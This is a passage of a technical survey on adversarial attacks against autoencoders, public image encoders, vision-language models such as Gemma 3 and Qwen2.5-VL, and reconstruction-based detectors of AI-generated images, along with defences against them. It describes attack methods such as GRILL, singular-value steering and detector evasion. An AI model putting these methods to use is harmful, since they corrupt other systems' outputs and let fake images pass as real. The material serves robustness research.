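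DeiT3 is hard to account for with any of these explanations. The perturbation that Lee and colleagues built from its parameters fooled DeiT3 itself less than 10% of the time, but it fooled the five older convolutional networks 43% of the time on average. DeiT3's parameters evidently contain patterns that can fool a network, but adding them faintly to a photograph usually doesn't fool DeiT3.

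## Making an autoencoder rebuild the wrong image

An attack on a classifier has clearly succeeded when it changes the label, but an attacker needs another definition of a wrong answer for networks that don't output labels. Papernot and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the parameters are also enough to attack networks trained on unlabelled data. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, are a good test of that claim.

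An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training requires only pictures, since the loss can be the distance between each picture and its reconstruction. Developers use autoencoders to compress images, remove noise, and spot unusual inputs, which the network tends to rebuild badly.

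A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the network then draws the code at random:

z = μ + σ · ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the distribution of each code close to a standard normal distribution. Nearby codes then decode to similar pictures, and a developer can generate new pictures by decoding random codes. The randomness in encoding hardly hinders an attacker, who can use the means of the code distributions instead of samples.

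An untargeted attack on an autoencoder is meant to ruin the reconstruction, while a targeted attack is meant to make the network rebuild a different image that the attacker has chosen.

### Matching another picture's latent code

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attempted the targeted attack. They looked for a change d to an image x that would

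minimize Δ(z_a, z_t) + C · ‖d‖, such that every pixel of x + d stays within its legal range

Here z_a is the latent code of the altered image, z_t is the code of the target image, and Δ measures how far apart they are. Δ was the L2 distance for ordinary autoencoders and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions for VAEs. The constant C sets the penalty for distorting the input.

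The attacker needs the encoder's parameters, a picture to alter and a single target picture. The attack doesn't require the decoder's parameters, because the decoder receives only the code and rebuilds the target if the altered picture's code matches the target's.

When attacking a classifier, an attacker can search for the largest C that still changes the label. An autoencoder has no such threshold, so Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, for each of 25 pairs of images. They used MNIST and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They measured distortion as a fraction of the distance between the original and the target, so a distortion of 1 is enough to turn the original into the target.

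Changes as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. As the distortion grew, the reconstruction moved towards the target almost linearly until the codes matched, after which more distortion brought it no closer. VAEs were slightly more robust than ordinary autoencoders, and the MNIST networks were much more robust than the SVHN ones. Tabacof and colleagues tuned C by hand and found some compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the reconstruction resembled the target. They concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

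They then ran the same test on classifiers. As Carlini and Wagner had also found, the target class's logit changed in proportion to the distortion, but its probability jumped suddenly because the softmax hid the trade-off. For example, if the target class trails the correct one by 8 logits and each unit of distortion closes the gap by 4, the target's probability after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units is 0.0003, 0.018, 0.5, 0.982 and 0.9997. The gap closes at a constant rate, but almost all of the change in probability happens between 1 and 3 units.

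Tabacof and colleagues suggested that the softmax therefore helps the attacker, but that can't be the whole explanation. The softmax never changes which logit is largest, so the label would change at the same point without it. A likelier reason is that an attack on a classifier can stop sooner. In the example, it succeeds just after 2 units. An attack on an autoencoder has to get nearly all the way to the target's code, because a picture halfway between a 3 and an 8 is no use to someone who wants an 8.

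### Deceiving people who share a compression model

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) begins with a reason someone might attack an autoencoder. Two people share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but can't change the data in transit, so they post a picture of a kitten on a web page, altered so that the VAE will rebuild it as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. If the sender likes the picture and sends it, the receiver sees the request instead of the kitten.

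The sender and receiver could also be the same system at different times. If a surveillance system stores its video as latent codes, anyone who analyses the recording later may see what the attacker chose. In either case, the decoder must be able to produce the target image, so a model trained only on faces would be unlikely to produce a payment request.

Kos and colleagues mainly attacked a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a second network that tries to tell its reconstructions from real pictures, which makes them sharper. They compared three attacks:

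- **Added classifier.** The attacker trains a classifier on the latent codes, then alters the input until this classifier gives the wrong answer. This takes labelled pictures of at least two classes, from roughly the same source as the training data.
- **Reconstruction loss.** The attacker alters the input until its reconstruction matches the reconstruction of a target picture. This takes one target picture, but the attacker has to run the decoder at every step.
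- **Latent code.** The attacker matches the code of a target picture, much as Tabacof and colleagues did. This also takes one target picture, and the decoder isn't involved.

Kos and colleagues counted successes automatically by encoding each reconstruction again and using a classifier to predict the digit from the new code. The table gives the average success rate over all 90 pairs of original and target digits, the average L2 size of the change, and the time needed to make 1,000 samples.

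| Attack | Success, MNIST | Success, SVHN | L2, MNIST | L2, SVHN | Seconds, MNIST | Seconds, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added classifier | 22% | no effective setting found | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| Reconstruction loss | 84% | 3% | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent code | 76% | 51% | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

The attack that needs the most data worked worst. It fooled the added classifier almost every time, but the decoder often produced something other than the digit the classifier predicted. For example, when the target was a 4, no reconstruction counted as a 4. The classifier could assign very high confidence to codes unlike any in its training data, and the decoder could not turn such codes into sensible images.

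More data barely helped the latent attack either. When Kos and colleagues replaced the code of a single target picture with the average code of every training image of the same digit, the average success rate on MNIST rose only from 76% to 78%. A single picture can be a bad choice, but an attacker can then try another. The 8 they had picked at random never worked as a target, whereas the average code of all 8s succeeded 12% to 100% of the time, depending on the original digit.

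Attackers need many steps. When Kos and colleagues applied the single-step fast gradient sign method to the reconstruction loss, without choosing a target, none of 100 VAE reconstructions turned into a different digit, and only two of 100 VAE-GAN reconstructions did.

These results are compatible with those of Tabacof and colleagues, although they sound much worse for autoencoders. Kos and colleagues counted how often the target appeared at one penalty setting, while Tabacof and colleagues looked at how much distortion it took. The latent attack changed MNIST images by an L2 distance of 2.96, compared with the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed to turn a digit into a random wrong class on an ordinary classifier. Some of the altered pictures had visibly changed. Of 12 SVHN samples aimed at 0, 11 came out as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, so a sender who transmitted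 them wouldn't have been deceived, and two more could be read either way.

### Attacking the code or the picture

The studies disagree about whether attacking the output directly works. Tabacof and colleagues tried to minimize the distance between the reconstruction and the target, but only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues thought this method resembled their own attack on the reconstruction loss, which they had found very successful.

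Their own results are mixed. The output attack worked well on MNIST, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it worked even better than the latent attack. But on SVHN it failed almost completely. When they looked at 100 SVHN reconstructions aimed at 0, about 85 from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the output attack.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) tests both attacks on the same networks. It plots the reconstruction's distance from the target against the distortion of the input, using 51 penalty values for each pair of images, and scores each attack by the area under the curve. A score near 100 means the attack failed. The networks include DRAW, which builds up a picture over several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one part at a time. The table shows average scores over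 MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

| Network | Attack on latent code | Attack on output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

The better attack evidently depends on the network. On plain VAEs the latent attack has a small advantage, but on DRAW it nearly fails while the output attack makes good progress. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attributed DRAW's resistance to its repeated steps and its attention mechanism. Attention does seem to help, but the evidence for the steps is weak. An attacker who has the whole network can choose the output attack, and DRAW without attention then scores 26, about the same as a plain VAE.

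Even so, no attack in this study made an autoencoder rebuild the target well without visibly distorting the input. This agrees with the first study by Tabacof and colleagues, but the scores for DRAW show that a researcher could easily mistake a poor attack for a robust network.

If the attacker can reach the latent code in transit, the encoder offers no protection. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) shows that altering codes after encoding can ruin the reconstructions of VAEs trained on digits, clothing and faces. Ordinary autoencoders resisted this attack better than VAEs, the reverse of what Tabacof and colleagues had found for altered inputs. Training on altered codes improved the VAEs' resistance. Lu and Chen say that the attacker only needs to see the decoder's outputs, but the attack they ran follows a gradient through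 the decoder. Without the parameters, an attacker would have to estimate that gradient.

### Layers that shrink the gradient

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argued that earlier attacks had made autoencoders look more robust than they are. They based their explanation on a layer's singular values, the factors by which its weights stretch or shrink changes in different directions. Some universal attacks exploit the directions with the largest singular values, but they focused on values close to zero.

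A layer is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest. Autoencoders are prone to this because the encoder discards some input directions to compress a large input into a small code, and training can make the imbalance worse. Backpropagation uses the same weights as the forward pass, so if a layer multiplies a change in some direction by 0.001, it also multiplies the gradient returning along that direction by 0.001. Two such layers shrink the gradient to a millionth of its size.

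A gradient this small is accurate for tiny changes in that direction, which have almost no effect. It can still mislead an attacker who is allowed to make larger changes, because these may switch neurons on or off and reach a region where the network is much more sensitive. This is an unintended form of gradient masking.

The remedy that Ramanaik and colleagues propose is a new loss, which they call GRILL. The simplest version multiplies two distances. Let A be the distance between the latent codes of the altered and original images, and let B be the distance between their reconstructions. The attacker maximizes A · B without exceeding an L∞ budget. By the product rule, the gradient is

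∇(A · B) = A · ∇B + B · ∇A

If an ill-conditioned decoder reduces ∇B almost to zero, the first term disappears, but the second remains as long as the reconstruction has changed at all, because ∇A passes only through the encoder. The attack starts from a little random noise because, with no change to the image, A and B would both be zero, and so would the gradient.

Suppose that A is 3 and B is 0.2, and that for one pixel the slope of B has shrunk to 0.0001 while the slope of A is 0.5. An attack on the output alone uses only the slope of B, which is 0.0001. The product of A and B has a slope of 3 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1003.

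The encoder may contain ill-conditioned layers too. The full version therefore measures the distance δₖ between the two images' signals after every layer k except the last, and multiplies the sum by the distance δ* between the final outputs:

L = δ* · Σₖ δₖ

∇L = (Σₖ δₖ) · ∇δ* + δ* · Σₖ ∇δₖ

The gradients of the early layers pass through few other layers, so some of them should survive wherever the bad layers are.

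This derivation explains why the signal survives, but not why the distances should be multiplied rather than added. In the example, the plain sum A + B has a slope of 0.5001, which is usable. Multiplying a gradient by δ* doesn't change its direction, and Ramanaik and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels differences in size. The product probably helps in other ways. It balances the two distances by their relative growth, since maximizing a product means maximizing the sum of the logarithms. When the attacker builds one perturbation for many images, the product also gives more weight to batches whose outputs have already moved.

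The product seems to matter in practice. When Ramanaik and colleagues removed δ* and kept only the sum over layers, the attack became weaker on both networks they tried, especially the one with the most ill-conditioned layers. In another test, the attack grew stronger as they raised the share of layers used from 30% to 100%. Each step of the attack took the same amount of computation as a step of an ordinary latent attack.

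### Where GRILL gained and where it didn't

Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders, mostly with universal perturbations, which they optimized over a set of images. They compared GRILL with attacks on the output and on the latent code, using three measures of distance.

| Autoencoder | Near-zero singular values | Gain over earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE, with a hierarchy of latent codes | In many layers | 38.11% to 56.66% |
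| DiffAE, with a diffusion model as decoder | In the last encoder layer | 13.89% to 16.31% |
| TC-VAE | None | Up to 12.66% |
| β-VAE | None | None |
| MAE, a masked autoencoder | None | None |

The gains are increases in the L2 distance between the reconstructions of the original and altered images. For NVAE, Ramanaik and colleagues write that GRILL increased distortion "from 38.11% to 56.66%", most likely meaning that the gain over the older attacks was between those two figures.

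The order of the table fits their explanation fairly well, since the largest gain came on the network with the most near-zero singular values. TC-VAE doesn't fit, and Ramanaik and colleagues accept that GRILL must have some further advantage there. They also found that most gradient values were close to zero during the older attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, while GRILL's were more spread out. This is weak evidence by itself, because multiplying any loss by a large number would also spread out the gradients.

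Running the decoder took too much computation for NVAE and DiffAE, so both GRILL and the older attacks used only the encoder. The comparison therefore left out the older output attack on the two networks where GRILL did best. This omission matters because the output attack was so much better on DRAW.

The budgets also differed, ranging from 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE and from 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even the smallest DiffAE budget is about 54/255, nearly seven times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Ramanaik and colleagues also showed some DiffAE portraits altered individually with a budget of 0.08. In these, GRILL clearly damaged the reconstruction, while the older attacks often did not.

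GRILL is untargeted, so it can spoil the reconstruction of the kitten picture but can't turn it into a payment request. Spoiling the reconstruction is enough against a system that judges images by their reconstruction error. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) fooled detectors of AI-generated images that work this way.

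### Moving the latent code back

Most defences for VAEs change how the model is trained. β-VAE gives more weight to the Kullback–Leibler term, and TC-VAE penalizes statistical dependence between the numbers in the code. Barrett and colleagues limited how fast the encoder's and decoder's outputs can change with their inputs.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, left the trained network alone and corrected the latent code instead. Their idea was that an altered picture still looks like the original, so a code that explains it well should be close to the original's code. The encoder's answer is wrong, but the decoder can be used to check it. The defender looks for codes with a low value of

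U(z) = −ln p(x_a | z) − ln p(z)

The first term is low if the code decodes to something like the submitted picture x_a, and the second is low if the code is typical for the network. The defender runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, starting from the code the encoder produced. This method gives the code a random push, follows the gradient of U for a few steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position at random, favoring better ones. After hundreds of rounds, the code has usually moved to a more plausible region, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the new code.

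Kuzina and colleagues attacked the encoder with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. They also trained a simple classifier on the latent codes and attacked the classifier. The table shows scores without and with the defence. The attacks had a budget of 0.1. A similarity of 1 means the attack did not change the reconstruction. Color MNIST is MNIST with coloured digits.

| Dataset | Similarity under attack | Classifier score, no attack | Classifier score under attack |
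|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Color MNIST, digits | 0.36 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.16 |

The defence clearly helped the reconstructions, and on Color MNIST it almost cancelled the attack, but it helped the classifier much less. Kuzina and colleagues state that performance on unattacked inputs doesn't suffer. This holds for the reconstructions, whose error fell, but not for the classifier, whose score dropped on all three datasets. The classifier had learned from the encoder's original codes, and the defence moves those codes even when the input hasn't been attacked.

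The retrained networks gave mixed results. β-VAE raised the similarity on Color MNIST from 0.36 to 0.75 but lowered it on Fashion MNIST from 0.59 to 0.52. For two methods that train the encoder to give similar codes to similar inputs, the published digit scores on Color MNIST were 0.73 to 0.94 at the same budget, far above the 0.16 in the table. Kuzina and colleagues suspected an error in those figures, because the published reconstruction errors were about five times their own.

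In the main tests, the attacker didn't know about the defence. Kuzina and colleagues considered this reasonable because the defence uses the decoder, and an attacker might have only the encoder. But an attacker with all of the network's parameters has both. In a smaller test, Kuzina and colleagues let the attacker account for the defence's sampling and found the attack much harder to carry out.

Ramanaik and colleagues took up that harder problem by putting the sampling defence into each of their five autoencoders and optimizing the attack through it. Compared with the strongest older attack under the same conditions, GRILL increased the distortion by up to 101.99% on NVAE, 77.59% on β-VAE, 34.96% on TC-VAE and 15.30% on DiffAE. GRILL again brought no gain on MAE. The defence had weakened the older attacks so much that GRILL had a large advantage even on β-VAE, where it had none before.

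These percentages measure GRILL's improvement over another attack, not how much damage it did despite the defence. Distortion was still lower with the defence than without it, so the sampling gives some protection even against an attacker who knows about it. But like diffusion purification, the sampling combines randomness with a long computation, so better attacks may weaken it too.

### Vision-language models

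A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and writes an answer. A vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a small connecting module converts these into the form a language model uses, and the language model writes the answer. Developers have published the parameters of many such models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a white-box attack on them in which the attacker may alter the picture but not the question.

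Ramanaik and colleagues found near-zero singular values throughout two of these models, Gemma 3 with 4.3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 8.3 billion. They applied GRILL by treating the language model's logits as the output and its internal signals as the latent codes. On 300 pictures, they measured how similar in meaning Gemma 3's answers were before and after the attack. At every budget tested, GRILL changed the answers more than five other attacks did. For Qwen 2.5 they gave only examples, because a full test would have taken too much computation. In those examples, the other attacks did about as much damage as GRILL at larger budgets.

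They call these results preliminary, and the perturbations may also be too small to survive in an image file. The budgets for Gemma 3 ran from 0.0005 to 0.0009. If pixels run from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary file would round the whole perturbation away. The attacker would have to feed the unrounded pixel values directly into the model. The result is evidence about Gemma 3's sensitivity, but it isn't yet an attack that someone could carry out with a picture on a web page.

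In a follow-up, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) made the near-zero singular values the target of their attack. They altered the picture so that a layer's input pointed in the directions that the layer shrinks most. The layer then erased much of the information about the picture, leaving the language model little to describe. Steering the input towards the most amplified directions instead did only minor damage.

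The tests used 100 pictures per model, with budgets of 0.002 to 0.005. The table shows how much more the method lowered the similarity between the answers than did the strongest of six other attacks, which did not include GRILL.

| Model | Layers with a singular value below 0.001 | Further loss of similarity in meaning | Further loss of similarity in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.90% | 7.90% to 19.74% | 30.50% to 97.93% |
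| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.67% | Up to 7.46% | Up to 18.90% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.22% | Up to 0.80% | Up to 3.07% |

Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the small gain on Gemma 3 to its having about half as many such layers as the other models. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and the pattern doesn't hold between the other two. LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of these layers than Qwen2.5-VL, but the attack harmed Qwen2.5-VL far more. The attack also needs a little data beyond the picture itself, because the researchers chose which layers to use by testing each one on a small set of validation images.

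*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients only through the vision encoder, so attackers may not need the language model. The attack takes much less memory and time than backpropagating through the whole model, and it remained effective on several models. It skips the larger part of the network, just as Tabacof and colleagues matched latent codes without running the decoder.

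## Encoders and image detectors built on published weights

Many developers download a public encoder, like those inside vision-language models, and build private parts on top of it. An attacker can download the same encoder and compute its gradients, but lacks the private parts and may not know what task they perform. Some detectors of AI-generated images are similarly exposed because they rely on autoencoders that anyone can download.

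Most encoders in these studies are trained with self-supervised learning, which doesn't need labels. In one common method, the encoder learns to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs. A developer then adds a small classifier, called a head, and trains it to predict labels from the vectors.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on the encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model built on the public encoder SigLIP. The attack changes each pixel by up to 3/255 to turn the encoder's output away from its original direction, without using the question or the language model. Accuracy fell from 95.94% to 70.97% on yes-or-no questions, and from 77.12% to 32.70% on questions that called for neither a yes or no nor a number. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream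 Tasks* (2025) describes a similar attack on CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for pictures and captions, that also disrupts its attention mechanism.

### One perturbation for an unknown task

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, built a universal perturbation from an encoder without knowing the later task. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a second network to turn a fixed random input into the perturbation, and minimizes a loss with three parts:

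L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q

L_adv = log( e^(s(x′, x)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(x′, xⱼ)/τ) )

L_hfc = −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖₂

L_q = ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here x′ is the altered version of image x, the xⱼ are other images, and s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The first part falls as x′ becomes less like x and more like the other images. With one other image and τ = 1, it is the similarity of x′ to x minus its similarity to the other image. If these similarities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.7. If the attack changes them to 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is −0.2.

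Zhou and colleagues found that moving the feature vector isn't always enough, because the vector may stay among those of its original class. The second part therefore rewards changes to fine texture, isolated by the filter H, because networks rely heavily on texture. The third part keeps the perturbation small, and the attack also caps each change at 10/255.

They tested 14 self-supervised training methods, each with one encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The later tasks used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL10 (a collection of everyday photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The perturbation changed the classifier's answer about 76% of the time on average across all combinations, with results ranging from 30.11% to 97.42%. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded about 91% of the time.

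The attack also worked on image search, which finds pictures with similar feature vectors. On STL10, the perturbation reduced search precision for six encoders from 63–81% to 22–25%.

### What the substitute images contributed

AdvEncoder needs unlabelled pictures to train its second network. Zhou and colleagues used either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and concluded that the attack works better when these pictures resemble the encoder's training data. Their success rates, averaged over the 14 methods and four tasks, don't support this for the encoders trained on CIFAR-10:

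| Encoder's training data | Attacker uses CIFAR-10 | Attacker uses ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.6% | 76.6% |

ImageNet pictures worked better on both groups of encoders, even though they were unrelated to the first group's training. For that group, they worked better than the actual training images, probably because ImageNet's pictures are larger and more varied.

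An attacker without any images can use Fast Feature Fool, which works only by increasing a network's activations. Zhou and colleagues tested it on six ImageNet encoders with STL10 as the downstream task. Its average success rate was 48.8%, compared with 56.3% for AdvEncoder using CIFAR-10 images. The substitute images account for at most this 7.5-point difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

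### Matching a chosen picture

AdvEncoder makes a classifier that uses the encoder's output give wrong answers, but the attacker can't choose those answers. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a target, called a "threat image". The attacker alters other images until the encoder gives them almost the same feature vector as the threat image. The classifier receives only the vector, so it should give them all the same label as the threat image, whatever task it was trained for.

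As in AdvEncoder, a second network produces the perturbations, but it makes a different one for each picture. The attacker trains it to minimize

2 · ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂

where E is the encoder, xₜ is the threat image and G(x) is the perturbation for picture x. The first term is essentially the latent attack on autoencoders, without a decoder. The individual perturbations turned out to be essential. When Lei and colleagues used a single fixed perturbation instead, the average success rate on the three later tasks dropped from nearly 100% to 34.94%, 76.08% and 9.13%.

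They attacked ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the later classifier gave an altered picture the same label as the threat image. ANIMALS10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 task | STL10 task | ANIMALS10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

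Again, the encoder's own training images were not the best ones for the attacker to have, and on the animal task they were clearly the worst. It seems more useful for the attacker to have images that resemble the ones they will later alter.

The attacker needs a collection of pictures only to train the second network, which can then alter each new picture in one pass. An attacker who wants to alter a single picture could optimize it directly, as Tabacof and colleagues did with autoencoders, and would need only that picture and the threat image.

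The attack also worked on CLIP, with success rates between 67.67% and 100%. But the published settings give no numerical limit on perturbation size, so these rates aren't directly comparable with AdvEncoder's at 10/255.

"Targeted" also has a narrower meaning here than in attacks on a known classifier. If the threat image shows a spider and the later task is to recognise animals, the attacker can expect the answer "spider". But a classifier trained to read traffic signs will assign the spider to some sign, and the attacker can't predict which. All the tasks in the tests involved ordinary objects or animals.

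### Fine-tuning changes the encoder too little

A developer can fine-tune the encoder by training it further on the new task, so that it no longer exactly matches the attacker's copy. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL10, and their targeted attack then had average success rates of 84.26% to 100% across the encoders. They explain that the encoder's parameters are already close to their final values, so most of the change happens in the head. AdvEncoder also remained effective after full fine-tuning.

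Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, describe the attacker's position as "quasi-white-box" for this reason. They also tried several common defences on a traffic-sign classifier:

- They damaged the input in 19 ways, such as blurring it or adding noise. Even at the highest strength, AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time.
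- They removed some of the encoder's parameters. The attack weakened only slightly once at least 60% were gone, by which point accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%.
- They trained only the head on adversarial samples. The average success rate of AdvEncoder and a similar attack stayed above 50%.

The third result is the most informative because the private part of the network was both secret and trained to resist attack. Even so, the vector it received from the encoder was already misleading.

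Retraining the encoder itself helps more but can damage the general-purpose features that make it useful. Zhou and colleagues proposed a compromise, Gen-AF, which adversarially trains the encoder with very small steps and then retrains its least sensitive layers on clean images.

### Adding a private encoder

ZePAD, a defence that Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, proposed three months before the targeted attack, uses three encoders. Two are public encoders that the developer retrains on adversarial samples. The developer trains the third privately, using only clean images from the new task. Each has its own head, and ZePAD averages their answers with weights proportional to

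c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the highest probability that the head gives to any class. If the two public encoders' heads are 90% confident and the private one's head is 60% confident, they get weights of 44%, 44% and 12%. The idea is that the private encoder will be less confident on adversarial samples, which it has never seen. The formula adds little, however. In one test on five encoders, it gave 77.74% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.84% for a plain average.

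The table shows average results for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with AdvEncoder as the attack. ImageNet20 is a small part of ImageNet.

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, ZePAD (attacker knows one public encoder) | Attacked, ZePAD (attacker knows both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% | 80.05% |
| STL10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% | 75.64% |
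| ANIMALS10 | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% | 86.80% |
| GTSRB | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% | 80.73% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% | 52.35% |
| SVHN | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% | 89.10% |

ZePAD clearly helps against AdvEncoder. It also did better than Gen-AF: in one comparison on STL10, ZePAD scored 73.26% under attack and Gen-AF scored 62.28%. ZePAD's gains on clean images are less impressive than they look, because it includes a whole encoder trained on the new task. Zhou and colleagues had already reached 90% to 95% on SVHN by training similar encoders in the ordinary way.

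Lei and colleagues also say that a developer needs to retrain the public encoders only once for many tasks, but this works less well when the tasks differ. Public encoders retrained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under attack of 55.00% on traffic signs and 59.47% on SVHN's house numbers, about 20 and 27 points lower than encoders retrained for each task.

The table's last column reports what Lei and colleagues call the white-box scenario, in which the attacker knows only the published versions of the two public encoders, and not the retrained parameters, the private encoder or the heads. That may be why knowing the second encoder helped the attacker so little. Lei and colleagues didn't test an attacker who has the whole system and follows gradients through the weighted average, or one who alters each picture individually. So far, ZePAD's results mainly show how well it resists perturbations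 made for a different version of the network.

Belousov and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation and leaves the encoder unchanged. They reduce each colour channel to a few levels by dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, and then blur the picture slightly. An undefended classifier built on the public encoder DINOv2 correctly classified 94.89% of clean images but none of those attacked with projected gradient descent. With three levels per channel and blur, it correctly classified 90.83% of clean images and 88.99% of attacked ones. Blur alone was almost as effective against this attack (88.60%), but less effective than dithering and blur together against an attack designed to survive changes to the picture (69.72%, compared with 79.55%).

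Belousov and colleagues report that dithering also remains effective when the attacker accounts for it. Their description of this attacker mentions the dithering but not the blur, so an attack that accounts for both might do better.

### Detecting images by rebuilding them

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, are latent diffusion models. They remove noise from a latent code, and the decoder of an autoencoder then turns the finished code into a picture. A picture made this way usually survives another trip through the same autoencoder with little change, while a photograph loses more detail. AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, uses this difference:

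error(x) = LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

E and D are the encoder and decoder, and LPIPS measures the visible difference between the picture and its reconstruction. If that difference is small, the picture is probably AI-generated. The detector needs no training, and its operator can cover another generator by adding that generator's autoencoder.

Some detectors call a picture fake if a published autoencoder reconstructs it with low error. Someone who makes a fake picture with an open model on their own computer has to run its decoder, and the encoder comes in the same download. Demchenko and colleagues point out that the autoencoder essentially is the classifier, so this person automatically has white-box access. The attacker may not know which other autoencoders the detector uses, or how low the error must be for a picture to count as fake.

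Demchenko and colleagues tried two ways of raising the error. The latent-space attack maximizes

‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂

which moves the code of the altered picture away from the original code, ideally to a place from which the decoder can't rebuild the picture well. The pixel-space attack maximizes the error itself:

LPIPS(x + η, D(E(x + η)))

Each attack took 20 gradient steps from a random start. Neither needs a training image, a second picture or a query to the detector.

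They tested AEROBLADE and two later detectors, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, which makes plain backgrounds matter less, and RDD also compares the picture with a rotated copy. The results are AUROC scores, where 1 means that every generated picture looks more suspicious than every photograph, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means that the photographs tend to look more suspicious.

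All three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or lower when each pixel could change by 3/255 or 4/255. The pixel-space attack was stronger, as expected, because it targets the quantity the detectors measure. It was also more visible by LPIPS, at about 0.38 for a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.24 for the latent-space attack.

### Several autoencoders at once

A detector can run several autoencoders and use the lowest reconstruction error, which in principle makes the attack harder. Suppose a picture made with Flux has an error of 0.10 with Flux's autoencoder and 0.14 with Stable Diffusion 3.5's, and the detector labels anything below 0.20 as fake. If the attacker raises only the first error, to 0.40, the lowest is 0.14 and the detector still catches the picture.

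In the tests, however, a perturbation made for one autoencoder usually raised the reconstruction errors of the others too. Attacks on a single autoencoder remained effective against detectors that combined the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Even without an attack, combining autoencoders didn't always improve detection, probably because the newer ones reconstruct photographs well too. Detectors that used only Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder tended to be the most robust, whichever autoencoder the attacker had targeted.

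### Countermeasures for detectors

Demchenko and colleagues compressed and blurred the altered pictures, as often happens online. Light JPEG compression improved detection slightly, but stronger compression made it worse. They didn't test a defence designed for these attacks.

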